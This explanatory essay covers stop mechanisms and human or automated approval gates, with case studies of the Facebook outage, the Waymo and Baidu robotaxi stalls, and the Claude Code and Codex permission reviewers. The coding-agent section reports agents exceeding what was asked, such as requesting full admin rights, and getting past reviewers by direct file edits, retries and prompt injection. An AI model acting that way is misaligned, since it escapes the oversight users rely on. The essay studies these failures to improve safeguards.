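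Some laws require operators to have a way of stopping an AI system, and most operators would want one anyway. But even a stop command with the highest priority must wait for the least important agent if it needs something that agent holds. Suppose the stop routine first has to mark the agent's job as cancelled in a shared task list, and the agent has locked that list while it waits for the manager to land. The stop routine must then wait until the manager lands too. Priority inheritance cannot shorten the wait, because the agent is not waiting for processor time.

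The simplest safe stop is a flag that the agent checks between actions. This lets the agent finish its current step and release its locks before it stops. But an agent waiting at a blocking gate takes no further actions, so it may never check the flag. The designer can fix this by letting either an answer or a stop request end the wait.

An agent that malfunctions may also ignore the flag, so there must be a way to end its program from outside. A forced stop can leave locks held and changes half made, so it makes sense to set the flag first and force the stop only if the agent has not finished within a few seconds. The agent may need to delay a stop briefly to avoid interrupting a payment partway through, much as kernel code disables interrupts. That delay needs a strict limit and must never include waiting for a person.

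More generally, a stop must not need anything that the agents it is meant to stop can hold, use up or break.

| What the stop relies on | How agents can block it | An independent alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' message queue | Thousands of tasks are ahead of the stop, or the agent reads no messages while it waits. | A channel that carries only stops, read by a separate program |
| The agents' account or password | An agent changes the password or uses up the account's limit on requests. | An account that the agents can neither use nor change |
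| The agents' network | Their traffic fills it, or a faulty command disconnects it. | A separate connection, or a permission that expires unless someone renews it |
| The agent's cooperation | The agent is stuck and never checks the flag. | A program or switch that can end the agent from outside |

### The Facebook outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. The outage shows what happens when the people in charge can reach a failed system only through that system. No AI agent was involved, and the engineers were trying to repair a system, whereas a stop command shuts one down.

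Facebook (2021) described the sequence in a report the next day. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess the spare capacity of the backbone, the company's private network between its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook had an oversight gate, an automated tool to check such commands and block dangerous ones, but a bug in the tool let this one through. Communications of the ACM later asked for more detail about the tool, and the company declined to provide any.

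A second failure followed within moments. Facebook's smaller sites run servers for DNS, the system that translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If one of these servers cannot reach the data centres, it is designed to treat its own connection as faulty and stop announcing itself to the rest of the internet. This is sensible when one site has a problem, since other sites can take over. With the backbone down, however, every site lost contact and stopped announcing itself at the same time, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still working.

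The engineers could not connect to the data centres over the normal network. Their out-of-band access, a separate route for such emergencies, was also down, and Facebook did not explain why. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had also stopped working because they depended on DNS. Richard (2022), a reliability engineer at the company, also traced the tool problems to the cause of the outage in a conference talk, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

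Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres in person. This did not depend on the network, but it was slow because the buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was designed to be hard to alter, even with physical access. The company argued that much better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

That may be right for repairs, but six hours is too long to wait to stop an agent that is sending out payments every second. An emergency route for repairs needs strong protection because an intruder could use it to change anything. A stop route can be limited to ending the agents' programs or canceling their permissions, so an intruder could interrupt the work but not redirect it. The stop route can therefore be easier to reach, at least where an interruption leaves the system in a safe state.

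The DNS failure shows a risk of permissions that expire unless someone renews them. Such permissions let overseers stop an agent without a working connection to it, because the agent loses its authority once the renewals stop. But if every agent depends on the same renewal service, one fault in that service stops them all, including those that were working properly and any that cannot safely halt where they are. Separate renewal services for separate groups of agents would limit the damage, and agents in the middle of a dangerous step need enough time left on their permissions to reach a safe state.

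Restarting carries its own risk. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and Facebook feared that a sudden return of traffic would overload electrical systems and cause new crashes. Its engineers brought services back gradually, drawing on regular "storm" drills in which they take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never run a drill with the entire backbone down. Pathfinder's tests had a similar gap, since they stopped at the data rates the team expected. A stop command that works on one idle agent also needs a trial with the queue full, the network disconnected and an agent holding a lock while it waits for an answer.

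## Robotaxis that waited for remote staff: San Francisco and Wuhan

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, show what a blocking gate can do on a public road. Waymo runs more than 3,000 of them in six American cities, and its remote staff answer requests from the cars but do not drive them. A car that waits for an answer in a traffic lane holds a lane other people need, much as the payment agent locked the company account before asking the manager. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused Waymo's cars to send more requests than its staff could answer promptly. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan, apparently after losing contact with the company's computers.

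### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, Waymo (2026) described what its cars did. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. In some cases it also asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it waits until they answer. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days after the blackout, the company had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

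The filing gives this sequence:

- **Noon:** The first signals fail. For several hours the cars cross dark junctions without notable problems.
- **About 3 PM:** Waymo begins returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power.
- **About 5 PM:** Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level and answers slow down. Some cars stand at dark junctions and add to the congestion.
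- **About 5:55 PM:** Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the work of parking or recalling its cars.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 of what the regulator calls stoppage events, in which a car stands for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car.

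The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), summarising a public hearing in March 2026, reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved and that one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

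The accounts disagree on how many robotaxis stalled. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a press release from the senator's office, also gives a figure of about 1,500 vehicles. Both seem to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. There were 1,593 stops and 829 cars in the area, or almost two stops per car.

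Not every stop happened at a dark signal, either. Waymo attributes some to heavy traffic and other drivers' erratic behaviour, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had an interest in a low estimate, since it argued in the same filing that the regulator needed no new safety rules as a result of the blackout. It also declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. The public figures therefore do not show how many cars the confirmation rule held up, or for how long.

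### Why the cars stalled together

Both ways of mapping locks onto oversight apply here. The waiting cars held road space, and they all needed attention from the same remote staff. When the staff couldn't keep up, the cars continued to hold road space needed by people who had nothing to do with Waymo.

Waymo (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey in a February letter that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time. Its fleet had over 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each person on duty. Waymo called its ratio of staff to vehicles confidential in the same letter and declined to give it at the San Francisco hearing two weeks later. The number of staff on duty on the evening of the blackout is not public.

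Such a ratio can work well as long as the cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van or roadworks. Suppose each of the 70 people takes 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can clear 140 a minute, and the cars send an average of 100 a minute. If the requests are independent, the number per minute has a standard deviation of 10. More than 140 requests in a minute would be over four standard deviations above the average, so the staff would almost never fall behind.

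A blackout makes the requests correlated. Every car in the district meets dark signals within the same few hours, so the average itself rises. Say it reaches 150 a minute:

1. Staff clear 140 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 10 a minute.
2. After 28 minutes, 280 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue now waits 280 ÷ 140 = 2 minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage event.
3. After 55 minutes, about the time between the surge and the suspension of service, 550 cars are waiting. A car that joins now waits about four minutes.

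Demand in this example exceeds capacity by only 7%. Even if requests fell back to 100 a minute at that point, the staff would still need another 14 minutes to clear the backlog.

These rates are invented, since Waymo has not published the real ones, and the calculation ignores the fact that a waiting car sends no new requests. If 829 cars send 150 requests a minute when all of them are moving, the rate drops to 140 once about 55 cars are waiting, and the queue stops growing there. To leave hundreds of cars waiting, a fleet of that size would have to send far more requests. At 300 a minute with every car moving, the queue would level off once about 440 cars, more than half the fleet, were waiting, each for a little over three minutes.

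Stalled cars can also delay each other. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observed that pictures from that evening show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). Suppose car A is waiting at a junction with car B behind it, and both have sent requests. Staff should answer A first, even if B asked earlier, because B can't move until A does. If an ambulance is stuck behind B, A's request should become the most urgent in the queue, which is priority inheritance applied to traffic. Smith doubts that a system built to treat each car separately could easily manage this.

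Smith also suspected that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests had made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have, but called this speculation. Waymo later told the city that it had set up a form of triage for operational problems.

### A fallback for lost contact but not for busy staff

Waymo told Markey in its letter that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests themselves before anyone answers. Most requests are therefore non-blocking, because the car keeps working on the problem and drives on if it finds a solution. The filing describes cars that had to wait for a person at some dark signals. Both accounts can be true, because the letter covers every kind of request, including checks on whether a car is clean.

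The letter also says that a Waymo car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But on 20 December the cars could still reach the staff, and they stood at junctions because the overloaded staff were slow to answer. Neither the filing nor the letter mentions a time limit after which a connected car stops waiting.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that it makes no such distinction. If nobody responds to a truck's request "for whatever reason", the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This rule is more robust because a vehicle often cannot tell why an answer is late, and under this rule it does not need to. Zoox, another robotaxi company, intervenes earlier. It monitors how busy its remote staff are, and when they near their limit it can bring in more staff, transfer requests to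 another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the companies have not published results from a comparable emergency.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies, and all of them refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how close a company's staff are to their limit on an ordinary day, or how small an emergency would overload them.

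### Waymo's two repairs

Waymo reported two changes by the end of January. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and leads them to request fewer confirmations.

An alert can shorten the delay before the company acts. In the example with 150 requests a minute, stepping in after 10 minutes instead of 55 would leave 100 cars waiting for about 43 seconds each. But requests trigger the alert, so it goes off only once the surge has begun. On 20 December that would have been about 5 PM, five hours after the first signals failed and two hours after Waymo's facilities had lost power. The alert also does nothing to clear the queue unless someone has a response ready.

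The regional flag deals with the cause, because one staff decision replaces many nearly identical ones. Someone who had heard about the power cut could have set the flag soon after noon. It can prevent a lasting queue without eliminating every request. In the example, reducing demand from 150 to 130 requests a minute is enough.

One decision now covers many junctions, so if staff mark too large an area, or leave the flag in place after the power returns, every car there works from the same wrong information. A general flag also does not include local details, such as a police officer directing traffic at one corner. The cars therefore still need to check each junction themselves and request help when something other than the dark signal is unusual. Staff should have time for those requests because they no longer have to handle a separate one for each dark signal.

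Reducing the number of requests has another advantage over answering them faster. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from remote staff. An overseer who hurries through a backlog may well make more mistakes like this.

### What California now requires

California has since tightened its rules, but mostly for cases where a person is trying to reach the company. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies must then direct their cars to leave it within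 two minutes.

The 30-second rule took effect on 1 July, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. It covers a dedicated telephone line and a voice link in each car, and the people who answer must know the car's situation. The rule addresses a failure on 20 December, when a surge in requests from cars also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders. A company can comply by reserving some staff for the hotline, so that emergency calls don't wait behind requests from cars.

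No comparable limit applies to how long a car can wait for remote staff to answer its own request. The regulations require these workers to have training and a valid driving licence, and to be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. The two-minute rule may expose the lack of a time limit. If a car in a closed area is waiting four minutes for an answer, an order to leave does not help unless it can end the wait.

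Companies must now also report immobilisations, including whether several of their cars were affected at once. But a stop counts as an immobilisation only if it happened in a traffic lane and someone then had to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Over 96% of the stoppage events on 20 December ended with the car driving on, so they would not count. A company could therefore have a serious shortage of remote staff and report no immobilisations, as long as each car eventually got an answer.

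Another law, SB 1246, passed in September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), it requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. If a failure affects a whole fleet, the company must immediately tell local authorities where its cars are and send technicians to those it cannot recover remotely. The state must also publish guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reported that a company faces a fine of up to $10,000 if its car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

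Enough communications capacity does not guarantee enough staff, since a thousand cars can each have a working video link and still wait for the same 70 people. An earlier version of the bill would have required one remote worker for every five cars, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), but the digest of the final law includes no ratio. In the worst case, if every car sent a request at the same moment and each took 30 seconds to answer, the last car would have its answer after two and a half minutes with five cars per worker, and after more than 21 minutes with 43.

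The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Waymo expand in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December blackout. CPUC staff ruled in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that this objection fell outside their review, because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for whether the cars drive safely. The staff did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and received its answer before approving the expansion.

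### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March, people in Wuhan began telling police that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had stopped in the middle of the road. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), and some passengers reportedly stayed inside for nearly two hours. Passengers could open the doors but hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

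One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when the car stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives Lu's account that repeated calls to customer service went unanswered and that, about 30 minutes later, an automated message cited a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. This suggests that Lu's car, at least, could still drive and needed only an instruction to do so.

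Wuhan's police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed more to a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central system than to a fault in the driving software. In July, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated this as fact: the cars had lost their link to the cloud, triggering a "minimal risk" procedure that stopped them where they were. But by early September Baidu had still not published a specific cause or described its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The lost link is therefore the most likely explanation, but neither the company nor the authorities have confirmed it.

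If this explanation is right, the Wuhan cars had lost contact with their overseers rather than being in a queue for them, and a larger staff would have made no difference while the link was down. The harm would then have come from the rule the cars followed when they lost contact. Facebook's DNS servers failed in a similar way in 2021.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. A few weeks later, China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, so companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter more cities (Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026), citing Bloomberg). The authorities had lifted the suspension by late July (San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026)). In early August, Apollo Go resumed service in three districts of Wuhan, away from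 the busiest central streets (凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)).

China has also drafted a mandatory national standard that goes further than California's rules on failures of remote assistance. The draft was completed in June. According to 凤凰网, it requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. This seems to cover what happened in San Francisco as well as Wuhan, provided that regulators count a late answer as a failure of assistance.

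### When is stopping a safe state?

A minimal risk condition is the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a lower limit, so that a vehicle cannot meet it by stopping just anywhere. A level 4 system is supposed to handle its own failures, while a level 3 system relies on a human to take over. Smith says that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it stops in a lane of moving traffic to wait for help when a human driver would not. On this view, if a company describes its remote staff as only advisers, its cars must be able to manage safely without their advice.

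| Situation | What the vehicle does without an answer | What it holds in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car at some dark signals, staff busy | Waits | Its place at the junction |
| Waymo car, contact lost | Drives on until it can pull over | No traffic lane, once it has parked |
| Aurora truck, no reply for any reason | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway | No traffic lane, once it has parked |
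| Apollo Go car in Wuhan, contact reportedly lost | Stopped where it was | A traffic lane, in some cases on an elevated road |

Whether a stop is safe depends on where it happens and how long it lasts. A parked car can wait for hours without harming anyone, but a car in the fast lane of a ring road is in danger as soon as it stops. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, every driver is supposed to stop for a few seconds, so the Waymo cars were right to stop at first. After four minutes, a car still waiting there was an obstruction. The cars needed a time limit on the wait and something better to do when it ran out.

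One option is to treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross, which the cars are designed to do. This fails open, which may be acceptable if the request was only an extra precaution, but not if the car has a specific reason for doubt, such as a person standing in the road. The other option is to turn off or pull over and keep the request open. This is almost literally a parked action. The car still carries its passenger and cannot finish the trip, but it has released the part of the road that others need.

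A car can pull over only if there is a free space within reach, and a car at the front of a jam may not have one. The car should therefore send its request before it reaches the junction. At 40 kilometres an hour, a request sent 200 metres ahead gives staff about 18 seconds, which should normally be enough, since Waymo puts its average response time at "a matter of seconds". If no answer has come by then, the car may still be able to turn into a side street or stop at the kerb, but most of these options are gone once it is at the stop line. Drone operators likewise decide before a flight what the aircraft will do if it loses contact.

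The number of vehicles that stop at once also matters, because several hundred robotaxis looking for a space in the same blacked-out district could fill the kerbs and then the lanes beside them. A company can keep that number down by withdrawing some cars while its staff can still answer the rest, as Zoox says it does. When Waymo ended its service on 20 December, it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion.

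## Approval prompts in coding agents: Claude Code and Codex

A coding agent writes and runs software for a user. When it waits for approval, it mostly delays that user, whereas a stalled robotaxi delays other people on the road. The user can also turn off the approval requirement, which people stuck behind a Waymo car could not do. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex, have published evidence that many users loosen or remove this requirement. Both companies now offer automated reviewers that answer most requests in the user's place.

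In its original default mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file, runs a shell command or uses the network. Codex works inside a sandbox, a set of limits on which files it can change and what it can connect to, and asks before it crosses them. Both prompts are blocking gates, because the agent stops until the user answers. The wait is short if the user is watching but can last all night if not. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m., but an unanswered prompt at 10:05 would have stopped it after five minutes.

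### What users did about the waiting

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), up from 93% in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. This difference is also weak evidence that people approve actions without reading them, because they may reject a plan when they would rather build something else.

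Other users approve whole classes of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the Claude Code command line had written such a rule. Rules that allow any shell command accounted for 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python for another 43%. The second kind is nearly as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had rules allowing all commands that begin with "python". One person had pre-approved a command that starts another Codex agent with its checks switched off.

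The most drastic response is to skip the checks, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, typically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

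A designer judging a gate therefore has to consider how people will respond to it. If waiting drives them to remove it, every later action goes ahead, including the ones they would have refused.

### Did people read the prompts they kept?

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

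The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they blocked. Both therefore blocked 137 commands, and neither blocked 110. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode blocked alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

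The study has several limits. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do damage. Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included more fast clickers. The commands were clearly dangerous, which leaves out the unclear cases that are hardest for automated reviewers. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the post announcing it as the new default. The study is good evidence that frequent prompts can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often an engineer guarding a live database would catch a dangerous command.

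*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes more generally from approval fatigue that requesting approval more often can make a gate less safe. As a rough illustration using Anthropic's numbers, suppose one gate requests approval for every command, and its tired reviewer blocks 5% of the dangerous ones. A second gate requests approval rarely and submits only 60% of dangerous commands for review, but its reviewer blocks 17% of those. The second gate still stops about 10% of all dangerous commands (0.6 × 17%), twice as many as the first, and would do better as long as it submitted at least 30% of them. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline in blocking, which the study doesn't establish.

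### Auto mode: a refusal that lets the agent continue

Anthropic's answer was to replace the person at most prompts with a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block an action. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, but sets aside any rule as broad as "allow every Python program".
2. Actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review.
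3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons through the same material and can clear it.
5. If the second stage also objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer route, without trying to get round the block.
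6. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic calls step 5 "deny-and-continue". In one internal case, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, but it chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked about 850 (8.5%). Adding the second stage reduced that to about 40 (0.4%). Because the agent carries on after a refusal, each of these false alarms normally leads to one retry, whereas if every refusal halted the agent, work would have stopped 40 times.

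The limits on repeated blocks bring in a person who can look for the cause. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur in about one in 16 million sets of three reviewed actions, so a run of three usually has a common cause. The agent may keep trying something it shouldn't do, or the classifier may lack information about the user's systems. Reaching the limit of 20 is weaker evidence of a common cause, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would get there through false alarms alone after about 5,000 reviewed actions.

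An unattended run has no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, it instead blocked the action and let the agent keep working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also removes an automatic stop for an agent that keeps attempting something harmful.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August. By late November, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

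### Auto-review: separating "no" from "no answer"

OpenAI released its own replacement, Auto-review, in April 2026. It leaves the sandbox in place. When Codex needs to go outside the sandbox, a second agent approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. After a denial, Codex must either take a substantially safer route or stop and ask the user.

The two companies give their reviewers different information. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. The agent therefore can't persuade it, and malicious text in a web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier may not be able to distinguish a job number that the agent looked up from one that the agent made up. Codex's reviewer also receives the agent's visible messages and relevant results, and can check files itself.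 This gives it more evidence but also exposes it to more misleading text.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the system interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 denials in the last 50 reviews. The second limit catches an agent that slips harmless requests between dangerous ones. An agent that gets one approval after every two denials never reaches three in a row, but it reaches its tenth denial at the 14th review. Because the second limit counts only recent reviews, occasional false alarms don't add up to an interruption over a long turn, whereas they could under Claude Code's running total.

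According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the action does not run if the reviewer takes too long. Codex reports the timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. A denial is a reason to give up on the action, but it may be sensible to try again after a timeout. If the agent received the same message in both cases, it could abandon useful work because of a slow server or treat a real refusal as a technical fault.

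Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, while Auto-review did so 3 times. That is 240 times fewer, in line with OpenAI's general estimate of roughly 200. The sandbox made review unnecessary for 93% of actions, so OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, which is similar to Waymo's regional flag. The snapshot can't show whether the 7 denials were right or how many of the 713 approvals were wrong.

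OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to change its default. In September 2026, OpenAI's permissions guide still recommended asking the user for approval on most tasks, and users of its desktop app had to turn on Auto-review in the settings.

### How often the automated reviewers are wrong

Published error rates for the two systems range from under 10% to over 80%, mainly because the tests differ. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, reported by far the highest error rate.

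| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions | Claude Code | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: tasks with deliberately unclear limits | Claude Code | 81% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, April: synthetic cases of overstepping | Codex | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August: commands planted in the tester study | Claude Code | 11% |
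| Anthropic with Apollo Research, August: synthetic attacks, after repairs | Claude Code | 7% |

The 17% comes from about 9 misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The newer 7% figure doesn't replace it, because it measures misses on attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of these attacks, the miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

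Ji and colleagues used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the acceptable risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 93 of these never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project folder. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often edited a file directly, which had the same effect as the command but was not reviewed. Among the 160 actions the classifier judged, it missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

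Unclear permission also explains most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March. The classifier usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

A second source of error is that a command's text may not reveal its effects. `make clean` runs whatever a project's build file specifies, which may delete temporary files or all the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 tasks with a hidden or overlooked danger. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval step. In a second set, where a tool the user had asked for secretly destroyed a file, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. The researchers used an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's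 classifier, so the rates for the product as sold may differ. But a better model would still have to infer a command's effects from its text.

Wu and colleagues' own system runs each command first, in an isolated environment without network access, and gives the reviewer a report of what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the system restores the earlier state, much as a database rolls back a transaction. Harm fell to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second, and the system blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones. It can't handle emails or payments this way, because their effects leave the isolated environment.

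Retries make it more likely that a dangerous action gets through. If a classifier independently misses each version of the action 17% of the time, at least one of three attempts will get through 43% of the time, and at least one of twenty 98% of the time. In practice the attempts resemble each other, so a classifier that caught the first would probably catch many of the rest. Still, the risk from retries is the main argument for stopping an agent after repeated denials, and it applies most strongly to unattended runs.

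Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real work, using a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and the two groups probably did different work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If others do the same, the most dangerous tasks will be concentrated in the manual group.

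Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file try to hijack an agent. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But even with the Claude models' checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the checks. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

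### Is this non-blocking?

The agent still waits at every review, so strictly speaking the gate still blocks, but the wait is much shorter. Wu and colleagues measured a median of 3.2 seconds for their own automated reviewer, and 95% of its answers came within 6.4 seconds. At the median speed, the 720 reviews in OpenAI's snapshot would take about 38 minutes. A person who needed two minutes for each would take 24 hours. At two minutes each, the 3 requests that still went to the user would add 6 minutes to the automated total.

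A short wait alone wouldn't make the design robust, since a fast reviewer can also fail. More importantly, a refusal no longer halts the agent, and both products treat a missing answer from the reviewer as a refusal of that one action. The agent can therefore continue even if the reviewer never answers, which is the goal of a non-blocking design. In the terms used earlier, this is a blocking gate that has a time limit and fails closed.

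There are still places where Claude Code waits for a person, and its rules for them differ:

| What the agent needs | What happens if no answer comes |
|---|---|
| A verdict from the classifier | Claude Code denies the action, and the agent normally continues. |
| The user's answer to a prompt before deleting a critical folder, in a terminal in auto mode | Claude Code denies the deletion after two minutes, and the agent continues. |
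| The user's answer where the user's own rule requires a prompt | The agent waits without limit. |

The two-minute countdown handles an absent user well. Pressing any key stops it and keeps the prompt open for as long as the user needs, so a user who is still thinking is not mistaken for one who has left. After three countdowns run out, Claude Code treats the user as away and denies such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

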